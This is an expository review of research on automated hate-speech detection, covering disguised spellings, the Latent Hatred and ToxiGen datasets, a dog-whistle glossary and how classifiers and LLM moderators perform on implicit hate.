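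Replacements written in ordinary characters were the hardest to detect. Qwen2.5-72B, a larger model, had an F1 of 0.574 on these and 0.891 on replacements written in Latin letters. Some of the Latin-letter forms are familiar abbreviations, which a model may have learned as insults. The scores for replacements with digits are less reliable, because only 13 offensive comments used them.

Guo and colleagues did not publish scores for the same comments in their original wording, so some of the misses may have been unrelated to the disguise. The models they tested are also no longer recent. Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026) found in *EvoHarmBench* that newer LLM moderators that do well on fixed tests do much worse when a program repeatedly revises the text. However, their data are Chinese and cover general abuse, spam and other violations rather than hate speech specifically.

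### Defences and their costs

An operator can restore the standard spelling before the text reaches the classifier. This step, called normalization, may include removing accents, replacing look-alike characters and running a spell-corrector. It leaves the classifier unchanged, but it works only if the corrector picks the right word. Correctors usually rely on lists of common errors and on words that differ from the misspelling by a few characters, while the spellings people invent are more varied. In the 2023 version of NoisyHate, spell-correctors restored between 58% and 76% of the disguised words.

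Normalization can also change a text's meaning. Removing accents turns the Spanish word for "year", *año*, into the word for "anus". Le and colleagues found people writing "sht" for "shot", which a corrector could easily mistake for a swear word. They also found "democRATs", where the capital letters spell an insult that is lost if a program converts everything to lowercase.

Le and colleagues trained a classifier on the sound codes of words instead of correcting the spelling. They also trained a BERT classifier on equal numbers of original and altered examples, taking the alterations from a separate collection of news comments. The table shows how often a program that searched for damaging alterations made each system misjudge abusive texts it had previously classified correctly. The ranges cover three datasets, and lower figures are better.

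| System | Alterations written by people | Written by people or generated by rule |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, no added defence | 71–82% | 82–97% |
| BERT with normalization | 60–65% | 79–85% |
| BERT trained on altered examples | 30–41% | 67–72% |
| Classifier using sound codes | 2–15% | 84–92% |

The sound-based classifier's figures in the middle column are low partly because the researchers had used the same kind of sound code to find the alterations. Many altered words would therefore have been identical to the originals once the classifier encoded them. The classifier failed on most of the generated misspellings that change a word's sound, where it didn't have this advantage. Sound codes can also give unrelated words the same code, as standard Soundex does with "Robert" and "Rupert", so a harmless word that shares a code with a slur could cause a false positive.

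Training on altered examples gave the best protection when the test included both kinds of alteration, but more than two-thirds of the attempts to evade the filter still succeeded. Developers also have to keep collecting new disguises and retraining the model. Wu, Ji and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to Chinese in *Enhancing Chinese Offensive Language Detection with Homophonic Perturbation*, training language models on the links between a word's written form, sound and meaning.

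Adding pinyin to the prompt requires no retraining. *ToxiCloakCN* (2024) had already tried it on insults with sound-alikes inserted by a program, and Guo and colleagues write that the earlier researchers judged it ineffective. On the real comments from Xiaohongshu, it helped GPT-4o catch 16 more offensive comments but raised the number of false positives from six to nine. If only 1% of comments with sound-based replacements were offensive, GPT-4o's precision at the measured rates would be about 16% without pinyin and 12% with it. These estimates are rough because they rest on so few false positives.

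*Breaking the Cloak!* (2025) combines a network of characters that sound alike with a list of toxic words, so a program can trace a harmless-looking character back to an insult. The method depends on a good list, and one existing list already contained disguised words, which the researchers had to change back by hand.

### When there is no misspelling to correct

A spell-corrector can change "mor0ns" to "morons" because "mor0ns" is not in its dictionary and "morons" is one edit away. The classifier then receives a familiar insult. The same corrector can miss "googles", as Operation Google's participants used it, because it is also a normal form of the verb "google". The classifier then receives the same tokens for that word as it would from a harmless sentence about searching the web.

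Chinese sound-alikes use only valid characters, so a check for impossible characters misses them, but a filter can still trace them to the insult by pronunciation. The code word "Google" does not sound like the slur it replaced, so a filter has to use the surrounding words, as Magu and colleagues' classifier did, or already know the code. The same is true of emoji with coded meanings. A corrector can hide a newly coined slur by replacing it with a harmless word from its dictionary.

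Code words are also harder to understand because they are further from the original wording. In *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) altered COVID-19 falsehoods in stages. Code words hid the falsehoods from GPT-4o-mini sooner than misspellings did, but made the original wording much harder for the model to recover.

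## Latent Hatred and ToxiGen, two datasets of hate without slurs

Latent Hatred (2021) and ToxiGen (2022) are English-language datasets for training and testing classifiers on hate speech that contains almost no slurs. Most of Latent Hatred comes from the Twitter accounts of American hate groups. ToxiGen consists of statements that the language model GPT-3 wrote about 13 minority groups. Half of the statements were intended to be hateful and half harmless. Training on either dataset helps a classifier recognize implicit hate. However, most classifiers do worse on hate from a new source, and some flag harmless sentences that mention Jews or immigrants.

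### What searching for slurs leaves out

Most posts are not hateful, so a researcher who labels randomly chosen posts finds few examples of hate. Many earlier researchers therefore searched for slurs and swear words and labelled what they found. In *Latent Hatred*, ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021) report that 69.8% of the hateful posts in one such dataset, collected with terms from Hatebase, contained an expletive, compared with 3.2% in the Latent Hatred dataset.

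A classifier trained on the older datasets can score well just by detecting expletives. Such data can also cause the false alarms over group names that Jigsaw found in its early models. *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) cites an analysis of Social Bias Frames, a collection of social media posts in which more than 93% of the mentions of Jews were labeled toxic. The paper also gives examples of errors from five systems, including Perspective. Some systems failed to flag a claim that Black people are good at sports and entertainment but little else, and some flagged harmless sentences that mentioned minorities.

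### Tweets from hate groups

ElSherief and colleagues chose which Twitter accounts to study before looking at the wording of their tweets. They took the eight largest categories of hate group from a 2019 report by the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights organization that tracks such groups in the United States. These categories include white nationalist, anti-Muslim, anti-immigrant and Black separatist groups. For each category, they picked the three groups with the most Twitter followers and collected everything those groups' accounts posted from 2015 through 2017, about 4.7 million tweets.

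They kept tweets containing any of the 25 words most typical of each category. To remove open hate, they discarded tweets that HateSonar, a classifier trained on the Hatebase-derived dataset, labelled offensive, and tweets containing any word from two lists of slurs and swear words. The result represents only what these groups wrote about their favourite subjects in clean language, though the researchers call it representative.

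Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, then sorted the tweets into explicit hate, implicit hate and not hateful. Three workers read each tweet. At least two of them agreed on 95.3% of the tweets, but all three agreed on only 45.6%. By majority vote, 933 tweets were explicit, 4,909 implicit and 13,291 not hateful. (These counts add up to 19,133, slightly more than the published total of 19,112.)

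In the second stage, annotators sorted the implicit tweets by type. This was too subtle for the crowd-workers, who agreed less than 30% of the time in trials, so three research assistants trained for the task instead. They reached a kappa of 0.61 for agreement on 150 test tweets, and 0.55 when tested again halfway through. They judged that about 15% of the 4,909 tweets the crowd-workers had chosen were not hateful, which left 4,153. They did not recheck the tweets that the crowd-workers had called harmless, so some of those may be hateful.

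Irony, threats and claims of inferiority were rare. To find more examples, the researchers trained a classifier on the labelled tweets, ran it on unlabelled ones, and took posts from two other datasets. The assistants labelled the new posts too, which brought the number of implicit posts to 6,346.

| Category | What the posts do | Before additions | Final dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| White grievance | Present white people as the real victims of racism | 1,455 | 1,538 |
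| Incitement | Celebrate the power of the in-group, or praise hate groups and their ideas | 1,176 | 1,269 |
| Stereotypes and misinformation | Link a group with crime or terrorism, or deny atrocities against it | 1,032 | 1,133 |
| Inferiority | Imply that one group is worth less than another | 241 | 863 |
| Irony | Demean a group through sarcasm or humour | 134 | 797 |
| Threats and intimidation | Suggest that a group should suffer harm or lose rights | 57 | 666 |
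| Other | | 58 | 80 |

### From a post to its implied statement

For each implicit post, two annotators wrote down the target group and an implied statement, a short sentence that makes the post's suggestion explicit. Most of these statements name a group and then describe what its members are or do.

In one tweet, a user tells somebody that he is fine in a white-majority country, asks how Mexico is doing, and adds that "people come here because you couldn't build it". The tweet contains no slurs. A reader has to work out that "you" means Mexicans in general and "it" means a prosperous country, and read the question about Mexico as a taunt. The annotators labeled the tweet as inferiority, with Mexicans as the target and "mexicans are incompetent" as the implied statement.

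ElSherief and colleagues trained GPT-2, a predecessor of GPT-3, to write such statements from the post alone. For this tweet it produced "mexican people do not build things", which is close to the annotators' version but more literal. They suggested that moderators could use these explanations to judge flagged posts, and that a platform could show them to users before they post. They scored each explanation by how many words it shared with the annotators' versions, which is a crude measure because two sentences can share most of their words and still differ in meaning.

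### How the first classifiers did

The researchers trained several classifiers to separate implicit hate from harmless tweets, and compared them with two existing systems. All figures are percentages.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateSonar | 39.9 | 48.6 | 43.8 | 54.6 |
| Perspective | 50.1 | 61.3 | 55.2 | 63.7 |
| Support vector machine using words | 61.4 | 67.7 | 64.4 | 72.7 |
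| BERT | 72.1 | 66.0 | 68.9 | 78.3 |
| BERT with added paraphrases | 67.8 | 73.2 | 70.4 | 77.5 |

At least two-thirds of the tweets were harmless, so a program that labeled every tweet harmless would have been more accurate than HateSonar or Perspective. HateSonar scored low partly because the researchers had already removed every tweet that HateSonar had labeled offensive. The last system in the table was also trained on tweets translated into Russian and back. Sorting the hateful tweets into the six categories was harder, and the best F1 was 58.6.

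The last system missed 36.3% of incitement and 29.6% of white grievance, but only 9.3% of irony and 5.5% of threats. People often struggle with irony, so its low miss rate may reflect how the researchers collected the ironic posts. Most of the ironic and threatening posts came from the later additions. The researchers had warned that posts found by a classifier might be easier to classify, and that posts borrowed from other datasets might contain telltale quirks.

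In a sample of 100 hateful tweets that the system missed, 15% contained coded symbols such as triple parentheses. A quarter depended on how the writer presented a person or group, as in a headline about three convicted Muslims. ElSherief and colleagues tried to supply background knowledge by matching words in the tweets to entries in a database of facts, but this did not improve the scores. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) gives an example of how such matching can fail. In a tweet about Donald Trump's requests for foreign worker visas, a matching program linked "trump" to an article about playing cards. A language model asked to write background for the same tweet identified the man and the type of visa.

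### How GPT-3 and a classifier produced ToxiGen

Hartvigsen and colleagues generated their examples, which let them choose the groups and balance hateful and harmless statements about each. The 13 groups include Black people, Native Americans, Muslims, Jews, women, LGBTQ+ people, and people with physical or mental disabilities. The researchers worked in three steps:

1. For each group, they gathered a set of harmless sentences from blogs and news articles, and a set of hateful ones without slurs from a white supremacist forum and Reddit. To enlarge a set, they had GPT-3 write more sentences and kept the best.
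2. They put five random sentences from one set into a prompt as a list, and GPT-3 added another in the same style. This step alone produced 260,012 statements.
3. For another 14,174 statements, they used a method called ALICE, in which a toxicity classifier helped choose the words.

GPT-3 builds a sentence one token at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. ALICE keeps several unfinished sentences and extends the ones with the highest scores. Each score combines GPT-3's probability with the classifier's:

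score = ½ log P(next token | text so far) + ½ log P(class | text including that token)

The class is "harmless" for a hateful prompt and "toxic" for a harmless one, so ALICE favours hateful sentences that the classifier would pass and harmless sentences that it would flag. Suppose GPT-3, given a hateful prompt, assigns one token a probability of 0.4 and another 0.2, and the classifier rates the sentence 10% likely to be harmless with the first and 80% with the second. Because the weights are equal, the tokens can be compared by their products, 0.04 and 0.16, and the second scores higher. Without GPT-3's probabilities in the score, ALICE could choose nonsense that gets the desired rating from the classifier.

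The classifier was HateBERT, a version of BERT adapted to abusive language. In a sample checked by people, it missed 59% of the toxic statements made with ALICE and 27% of those made without ALICE.

The full dataset has 274,186 statements, and 98.2% of them contain no word from a list of profanities. Their labels come from the prompts, but GPT-3 did not always follow the prompt. When people checked 8,960 statements, they judged that only 58% of those generated from hateful prompts without ALICE were toxic, and 67% of those generated with it. They judged at least 90% of the statements from harmless prompts to be harmless. Ordinary readers would probably not consider roughly four in ten of the statements labelled toxic in the whole dataset to be toxic. The researchers also released labels predicted by a classifier trained on the human judgments, which may correct some of these errors.

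The readers made mistakes too. They judged a message thanking "MGTOW" to be harmless, probably because they did not know that MGTOW is a misogynist movement.

### Whether machine-written hate resembles the real thing

Hartvigsen and colleagues asked three people to read each of 792 statements and guess whether a person or a machine had written it. For 90.5% of the statements, most readers guessed a person. The text is therefore not obviously artificial, but this doesn't show that anybody would post it. ToxiGen's statements also come without a thread, author or image. The researchers prompted for sentences that name a group, which leaves out posts like those in Operation Google, where users replaced the group's name with a brand name. Mendelsohn and colleagues' later glossary of dog whistles covers such codes more directly.

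A better test is whether training on ToxiGen helps a classifier detect hate written by people. Hartvigsen and colleagues measured this with AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random hateful text above a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing. They tested on Latent Hatred, Social Bias Frames and DynaHate, a dataset that includes sentences people wrote to trick a classifier.

| Test data | HateBERT before | HateBERT after | RoBERTa-based classifier before | RoBERTa-based classifier after |
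|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen, checked by people | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Latent Hatred | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Social Bias Frames | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| DynaHate | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.54 |

Training on ToxiGen helped in every case, so machine-written hate has something in common with human-written hate. But the gains on human writing were between 0.05 and 0.19, compared with 0.36 or more on ToxiGen. A classifier that scored almost perfectly on ToxiGen still ranked a harmless tweet as more hateful than a hateful one about a third of the time in Latent Hatred. Some of the improvement on ToxiGen also came from statements that ALICE generated to fool HateBERT, so HateBERT's initial scores on them were low.

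### From one dataset to another

Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets*, tested whether what newer models learn from one dataset works on others. They took embedding models built on language models and trained them further to separate hateful from harmless text. An embedding model turns a whole text into one list of numbers. The table compares two of these models with LAHN, an earlier system, and Qwen3-8B, a general language model. All four were trained on Latent Hatred only. The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless texts, in percent.

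| System | Latent Hatred | Social Bias Frames | DynaHate | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAHN | 80.6 | 64.0 | 49.5 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.0 | 64.0 | 56.7 | 71.4 |
| Jasper (embedding model) | 81.7 | 73.7 | 63.9 | 80.8 |
| NV-Embed (embedding model) | 81.2 | 77.0 | 72.6 | 84.8 |

On Latent Hatred, the best new model beat LAHN by only 1.1 points, but on the other datasets NV-Embed beat LAHN by 13 to 23 points. Testing only on Latent Hatred would have hidden most of this progress. The new models' original training data may have included these public datasets, which would inflate the scores. Cheremetiev and colleagues checked the models' documentation and found no mention of the datasets.

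NV-Embed did better on ToxiGen than on the dataset it was trained on, and almost as well as when it was trained on ToxiGen itself (86.7). The move from real tweets to machine-written statements was evidently easy for it. Models trained on other datasets have more trouble with Latent Hatred. E5, a smaller embedding model trained on Social Bias Frames, scored 86.7 on that dataset but only 58.7 on Latent Hatred. Some of that drop may reflect a difference in labels, since Social Bias Frames labels posts by whether they are offensive, which is broader than hateful. None of these tests measures how accuracy falls as hateful vocabulary changes.

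Disputed labels probably limit the scores on Latent Hatred as well. Cheremetiev and colleagues looked at tweets on which their models confidently disagreed with the dataset's labels. One tweet sarcastically claimed that diversity means brainwashing white people into accepting their own destruction. The models called it hateful, but its label was "not hate". The researchers thought some of these labels were annotation errors, which would lower a classifier's score when it answered correctly. In other cases the models were wrong, as when they missed a hateful tweet that makes sense only to readers who know what the alt-right is.

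### Cleaning up older datasets

Labelling new data is expensive, so Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Generalizable Generic Harmful Speech Datasets for Implicit Hate Speech Detection*, looked for implicit hate in four older datasets. The share of harmful posts containing none of about 1,800 offensive terms ranged from 14% in the Hatebase-derived dataset to 71.7% in a dataset of racist and sexist tweets. The researchers argued that annotators had recognized some implicit hate and overlooked the rest.

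The researchers wrote 500 trusted examples with the help of GPT-4o and two human experts, trained BERT on an older dataset, and tested it on the examples. For each mistake, they found the 10 or 20 most similar training posts whose labels could have caused it. They tried deleting these posts, having GPT-4o relabel them, and combining the relabelling with added paraphrases that made the hate implicit. In most cases, the share of implicit hate that BERT caught rose sharply. After training on the racist and sexist tweets, BERT caught 6.4% of the hateful posts in Latent Hatred. Deleting the suspect posts raised this to 64%, and relabelling them raised it to 57.3%.

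The published F1 rose much less, from 0.512 to 0.588 after deletion and 0.607 after relabelling. With a recall of 0.064, the F1 for hateful posts alone cannot exceed about 0.12, so the published figure must cover both classes. The common version of F1 that fits these numbers is equal to accuracy. Half of the test posts were hateful, so on that reading the false positive rate rose from about 4% to 46% after deletion and 36% after relabelling, and the cleaned data made BERT flag far more posts, both hateful and non-hateful.

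The study's headline result is a 12.9-point rise in F1, from 0.355 to 0.484, on a dataset called THOS. It comes from a single pairing of training and test data, and from deleting posts rather than relabelling them. Openly hateful posts count as negatives in that test because they are not implicit, so a classifier loses points for flagging them.

### A moderator that consults Wikipedia

LLM moderators can work without a labelled dataset, but with a simple prompt they miss much implicit hate. In *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework*, Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak (2026) tried to improve detection by giving the moderator an adviser. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash for both roles.

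The moderator receives a post and the name of the group it concerns. It labels the post "hate speech", "not hate speech" or "unsure", gives a reason, and indicates whether to seek advice. If so, the program searches Wikipedia for background on the group and uses the results to set up a "community agent", which assesses the post from the group's perspective. No members of the group take part. If a post calls for a return to how things used to be in the American South, for instance, Wikipedia can supply the history of slavery and segregation. The moderator then combines the two assessments.

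Gajewska and colleagues drew 100 human-checked ToxiGen statements for each of six groups. The table shows recall in percent, except in the last row. A zero-shot prompt gives the model instructions but no examples.

| Group | Zero-shot prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Moderator alone | Moderator with adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 75 | 82 | 64 | 80 |
| Asian people | 22 | 54 | 39 | 68 |
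| Jews | 35 | 46 | 47 | 75 |
| Muslims | 33 | 56 | 33 | 79 |
| Women | 45 | 59 | 28 | 71 |
| LGBTQ people | 43 | 59 | 0 | 77 |
| Average recall | 42 | 59 | 35 | 75 |
| Average false positive rate | 2 | 5 | 0 | 3 |

The best prompt, which included a few worked examples, reached an average recall of 51%. The adviser's recall was 16 points higher, without more false positives. For statements about Black people, two of the prompts caught 82% and the new system caught 80%, although the paper claims the new system had the highest recall for every group.

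The moderator alone did worse than a plain zero-shot prompt to the same model and caught none of the hate against LGBTQ people. This may be because it could answer "unsure", in which case the step-by-step prompt is a fairer comparison. The samples are also small, so if half of each group's statements were hateful, a recall of 75% for one group would have a margin of error of about 12 points.

The system still missed a statement that most people working at cinema concession stands are Asian, and one asking why women are still fighting for a right to vote that they already have. Both sound factual. NV-Embed, trained on ToxiGen, caught more of the hate (88%) in its own ToxiGen test but wrongly flagged 14% of the harmless statements, though the comparison is rough because the samples differ. An operator also needs labelled data to train NV-Embed, while the consulting system has to call a language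 model several times for a difficult post.

### Flagging harmless mentions of a group

Classifiers trained on Latent Hatred can learn to react to the names of groups, although the dataset was meant to teach them to look past individual words. ElSherief and colleagues found that their classifiers too often flagged tweets containing words such as "Jew" and "Black". Four years later, Cheremetiev and colleagues found that NV-Embed, trained on the same dataset, flagged harmless tweets about Jews and immigration. They also tested it on one insult with different targets. It estimated the probability of hate at 0.41 when the target was "they", 0.53 for white people, 0.65 for Black people and 0.69 for Jews. A fixed threshold of 0.6 would therefore flag the insult when it targeted Black people or Jews but not white people, even though an insult to a protected group is hateful whichever group it targets.

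LLM moderators are similarly uneven. With the zero-shot prompt, Gemini flagged 10% of the harmless statements about Black people and at most 2% of those about any other group. It also caught far more of the hate against Black people, which suggests that it had a lower threshold for flagging statements about them. PsyPost's *AI hate speech detectors show major inconsistencies new study reveals* describes research in which several language models' thresholds varied with the group being discussed. *When to Invoke* (2026) adds that most efforts to improve implicit hate detection do not address such differences.

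Group names are only one cause of false positives. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, gave GPT-4o tens of thousands of comments that people had labelled harmless. Comments with an offensive term were more likely to be flagged, but they were much rarer, and about half of the false positives contained no such term. GPT-3.5 Turbo even flagged "Yes you are." when given no context. Among the eleven models they compared, larger ones generally made fewer of these mistakes.

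To look for a pattern, Wang and colleagues had three models describe who might have written each short comment and in what situation. These invented scenes were more often about politics, debates and conspiracy theories when a model had wrongly flagged the comment than when it had correctly passed it. Racial topics tended to be slightly less prominent in the scenes than in the comments. Because the scenes don't show how a model classified a comment, the researchers also added topic cues to comments and found that this could change the false positive rate.

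Many researchers never check for such errors. Aqsa Iftikhar and Ramesh Kumar Ayyasamy reviewed 56 peer-reviewed studies of hate speech detection from 2017 to 2025. Vergani (2026) reports in *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* that only 30.4% of them fully addressed implicit hate, and 35.7% fully reported an analysis of fairness or bias. Studies published after 2022 were about twice as likely as earlier ones to report such an analysis. Six of the 56 combined a language model with a structured source of knowledge, the approach Iftikhar and Ayyasamy recommend for interpreting cultural references and implied meanings.

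## The 2023 dog-whistle glossary and what language models know

In 2023 Mendelsohn and colleagues published the largest list of dog whistles up to then and used it to test GPT-3. The model gave the hidden meaning in 8.5% of its answers to a bare prompt. The share rose to 54.3% when the prompt defined dog whistles and asked what the term "secretly" meant. In 2024 another team used the same list and GPT-4 to collect 16,550 passages that appeared to use a listed term in its coded sense. Newer models seem to depend less on the wording of the prompt, but they still miss many coded expressions.

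### What an entry contains

The glossary has 340 English-language dog whistles with more than 1,000 surface forms (variants such as plurals and closely related terms). Mendelsohn and colleagues gathered them from academic papers, news reports, blogs and community-written wikis. Each entry links to a source that explains the term and gives at least one real example with notes on the speaker, date and setting.

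Every term has three labels, including register and persona. The register is formal for the 193 terms that began offline or that a mainstream politician might use, and informal for the 147 that began on the internet. The persona is the identity that the term signals. Racist terms are the largest group, with 76 entries, followed by antisemitic and transphobic terms with 73 each.

A term's type describes how it works. Identifying dog whistles include symbols, names insiders use for themselves and references to a shared culture. Enriching ones, which change the message, either replace the name of a group or name a concept. "Cosmopolitan" replaces "Jewish" by drawing on a stereotype. "George Soros" is what the researchers call a bogeyman, a person whose name stands for a whole group. Mendelsohn and colleagues class "New World Order" as a concept because the conspiracy theory is antisemitic but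 its name doesn't refer to Jews.

The entry for "sex-based rights" looks like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| In-group meaning | Trans people threaten the rights of women who are not trans |
| Persona | Transphobic |
| Type | Concept (value) |
| Register | Formal |
| Source of the explanation | A blog post by David Allsopp |
| Example | A tweet by the novelist J.K. Rowling from June 2020 |

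Allsopp compares the phrase to "family values" and considers it a slogan that sounds wholesome and is easy to deny. The entry therefore records a critic's understanding of the slogan. A lawyer discussing maternity leave could use the same words literally. Mendelsohn and colleagues warn that most terms in the glossary also have harmless meanings, which may be more common than the coded ones.

### Willie Horton in Congress

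To demonstrate the glossary, the researchers searched speeches in the US Congress from 1920 to 2020 for its racist terms. The share of speeches containing such a term began to rise during the civil rights era, after the Supreme Court ordered the racial integration of public schools in 1954, and kept rising until the 1990s. The search matched only the wording, so it also counted speeches that used "property rights" in the ordinary sense. The researchers say the curve matches what historians already knew and is not a new finding.

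The researchers also looked at who used each term. They took a standard score that places members of Congress on a liberal-to-conservative scale based on roll-call votes, and averaged it across everyone who used a term in a given period. "Property rights" shifted towards conservative speakers from the 1960s, but "welfare reform" did not until the 1990s. A term can evidently spend decades in ordinary use before it becomes a dog whistle.

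"Willie Horton" moved in the other direction. In 1988, the year of the Bush campaign's advertisement, the members who said his name were extremely conservative on average. The average soon became more liberal, and Mendelsohn and colleagues conclude that the name stopped working as a dog whistle once critics called the advertisement racist. The scores don't show why members said the name, but liberals probably brought up Horton to condemn the advertisement. If so, a keyword filter that listed his name would have flagged many of the dog whistle's critics.

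### Asking GPT-3 for the hidden meaning

Mendelsohn and colleagues then tested whether GPT-3 could give the terms' hidden meanings. They prepared 480 versions of the terms, counting an emoji and its description in words separately, and put each into 12 prompts for GPT-3 to complete. Ten of the prompts began with one of five definitions of a dog whistle, and two had no definition. Half of the 12 included the word "secretly", as in "'cosmopolitan' secretly means". The first author read all 5,760 answers. The table shows how many contained the hidden meaning.

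| | Without "secretly" | With "secretly" |
|---|---|---|
| No definition | 8.5% | 29.6% |
| With a definition | 43.7% | 54.3% |

The 8.5% underestimates GPT-3's ability to identify hidden meanings, because a term's ordinary meaning is a reasonable answer to a prompt with no hint. GPT-3 gave the hidden meaning of 80.3% of the dog whistles at least once, so the model contained the information for most terms, but many of the prompts did not elicit it.

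An LLM moderator whose policy only prohibits attacks on people for their race or religion is in a similar position to GPT-3 with the bare prompt. It may know a term's coded meaning, but it has no instructions to look for one, and the term's literal meaning doesn't violate the policy. The moderator also has to notice the term in a post, whereas GPT-3's prompt named the term to explain. But the rest of the post may contain clues that GPT-3 did not have.

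An operator can instruct the moderator to look for coded meanings, but the GPT-3 test does not measure how often it would then wrongly find them in ordinary words. Every term in the test was a dog whistle, so a model would have lost no points for that mistake.

GPT-3 gave the hidden meaning in 56.0% of its answers about formal terms and 29.4% of those about informal ones. The word "secretly" made little difference for informal terms. The rate varied by persona, from 22.9% for transphobic terms to 73.7% for homophobic ones, although the glossary has only six homophobic entries. Bogeymen were the easiest type (61.8%), while jokes (24.4%) and arbitrary codes for groups (26.1%) were the hardest.

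In another experiment, the researchers asked GPT-3 for examples of dog whistles in many different ways and compared its answers with the glossary. GPT-3 named 69.4% of the formal terms but only 12.9% of the informal ones, and the only glossary symbol it produced was the triple parentheses. An operator who built a word list this way would get many familiar political phrases and few of the codes people use online. The list would also need checking, because on average about two-thirds of the terms GPT-3 suggested most often were correct. The rest included open stereotypes and phrases such as "I'm not racist but".

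A small trial with GPT-4 came closer to moderation, because the model had to find the dog whistle in a real message. It identified both the term and its meaning in two of five messages, the ones with "cosmopolitan" and "inner cities". In a third, it picked out the coloured hearts and correctly linked them to the women's suffrage movement, but did not identify their use as a signal of transphobia. Another message included "Did you see Kyle?", which sounds like the Nazi slogan "Sieg Heil". GPT-4 correctly labelled the message white supremacist but gave a false explanation involving a hand sign. The prompt stated that each message contained a dog whistle, so this trial could not measure false positives either.

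### Why some slurs got low scores from Perspective

To test Perspective, Mendelsohn and colleagues took 237 hateful templates, such as "[group] are disgusting", from HateCheck, a set of test sentences for hate speech classifiers. They filled the gap in each with an ordinary group name, a slur or a dog whistle, producing 7,665 sentences aimed at Black people, Jews or trans people. The rest of each template stayed the same, so they could compare the effects of the three kinds of term.

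Dog whistles had the lowest average scores for toxicity, severe toxicity and attacks on identity. The slurs had lower average toxicity scores than the ordinary group names, and the difference was largest for antisemitic slurs. But the best-known slur for Black people nearly always made a sentence score higher than "Black people" did.

Mendelsohn and colleagues suggest that Perspective didn't recognize the other slurs as names for groups. Perspective learned from labelled comments on online forums, so if a slur was rare in those comments, the model had little evidence that the word referred to people. Ordinary group names may have raised toxicity scores, as they did in Jigsaw's early models. Some of the gap between group names and dog whistles may therefore reflect oversensitivity to the group names.

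Perspective scores comments by how readers would react to them, and a low score for a dog whistle is also not necessarily an error by that standard. Many readers would not think of Jews when they read an insult to "international bankers". A platform that wants to remove coded hate needs a filter that reflects what informed readers notice.

Large language models can also rely too heavily on individual words. In *Profanity as a cue*, Ye, Song and colleagues found that several models did worse on hate without profanity and on harmless texts with profanity. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service treated slurs as harmful even in sentences that praised the targeted group.

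### Separating coded uses from ordinary ones

Even with a complete glossary, a filter would still have to determine which sense of a word a writer meant. "Soy" usually refers to a bean, but some people use it to mock a man as liberal and effeminate. *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (Kruk, Marchini and colleagues, 2024) treated this problem as word-sense disambiguation, the task of deciding which meaning a word has in a particular sentence.

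They first tried the harder task of open detection, in which a model receives a sentence and has to find any dog whistle itself. They tested four models on 100 sentences, half of which contained a dog whistle, and recruited 62 crowd-workers for comparison. The table shows the percentage accuracy of the workers and two of the models.

| | Is there a dog whistle? | Which term is it? | What does it mean? |
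|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd-workers | 66.8 | 49.0 | 47.3 |
| GPT-4, no examples in the prompt | 85.0 | 59.8 | 54.6 |
| Gemini, a few examples in the prompt | 86.7 | 75.5 | 73.5 |

The models did better than the workers, who could choose terms and meanings from a list of options. But the models often sensed that something was wrong with a sentence and then blamed a provocative word that was not the dog whistle. Kruk and colleagues judged them too unreliable to build a dataset this way, so they gave the model more information:

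1. They searched Reddit comments from 45 controversial forums, and congressional speeches from 1900 to 2023, for the surface forms in Mendelsohn and colleagues' glossary. This produced about 7.1 million passages.
2. They gave GPT-4 a term, its coded meaning and up to ten passages that contained it. GPT-4 labelled each passage as coded or not and explained its decision.
3. They ran each prompt three times and discarded any passage whose label changed.

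Putting several passages in one prompt let GPT-4 compare different uses of the same term. It had previously worked well on 124 passages that the researchers had labelled by hand. Of the passages it consistently called coded over three runs, 95.7% were coded, and the best setting reached 96.2%. The researchers then applied the method to more than 100,000 randomly chosen passages to create Silent Signals, a dataset of 16,550 examples of 298 dog whistles. About 80% of the examples come from Reddit.

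The researchers also read 400 examples from the finished dataset and found a precision of 85.3%. At that rate, about 2,400 of the 16,550 examples are wrong. Precision may have fallen from 95.7% in the test simply because coded uses were rarer in the random sample. If half of the test passages were coded and GPT-4's error rates stayed the same, precision would fall this far when about 21% of passages were coded.

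Some of the apparent errors were dog whistles with a new meaning. The glossary lists "terrorist" as an Islamophobic term, but some Reddit users applied it to liberals. Counting such cases as correct raises the precision to 89.4%.

Most of the remaining errors were passages that referred to the coded meaning without attacking the group. In 2001, for example, Representative Cynthia McKinney said that Muslims feared the United States would turn "its terrorist campaign into a war against Islam". She was objecting to the association between Muslims and terrorism. Magu and colleagues' classifier had the same difficulty with tweets that exposed Operation Google.

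Information about the speaker might help with such cases. *The Surge of Anti-Semitism in German Social Media* (2026) describes testing language models on German posts with and without the author's name and username. The researchers expected the names to help models tell neutral or critical remarks from antisemitic ones. When the models only had to decide whether a post was antisemitic, the names generally improved the precision and recall of older models.

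### What GPT-4 may have left out

All 400 examples in the final check were passages that GPT-4 had accepted, so the check did not cover coded uses that GPT-4 had rejected. If GPT-4 never recognized a certain kind of joke, those jokes would be missing from Silent Signals, but the precision would remain high. A classifier trained on the dataset would have no examples of the jokes to learn from, and a test drawn from the same dataset would not reveal the problem. Such a test could also favour models that make the same mistakes as GPT-4.

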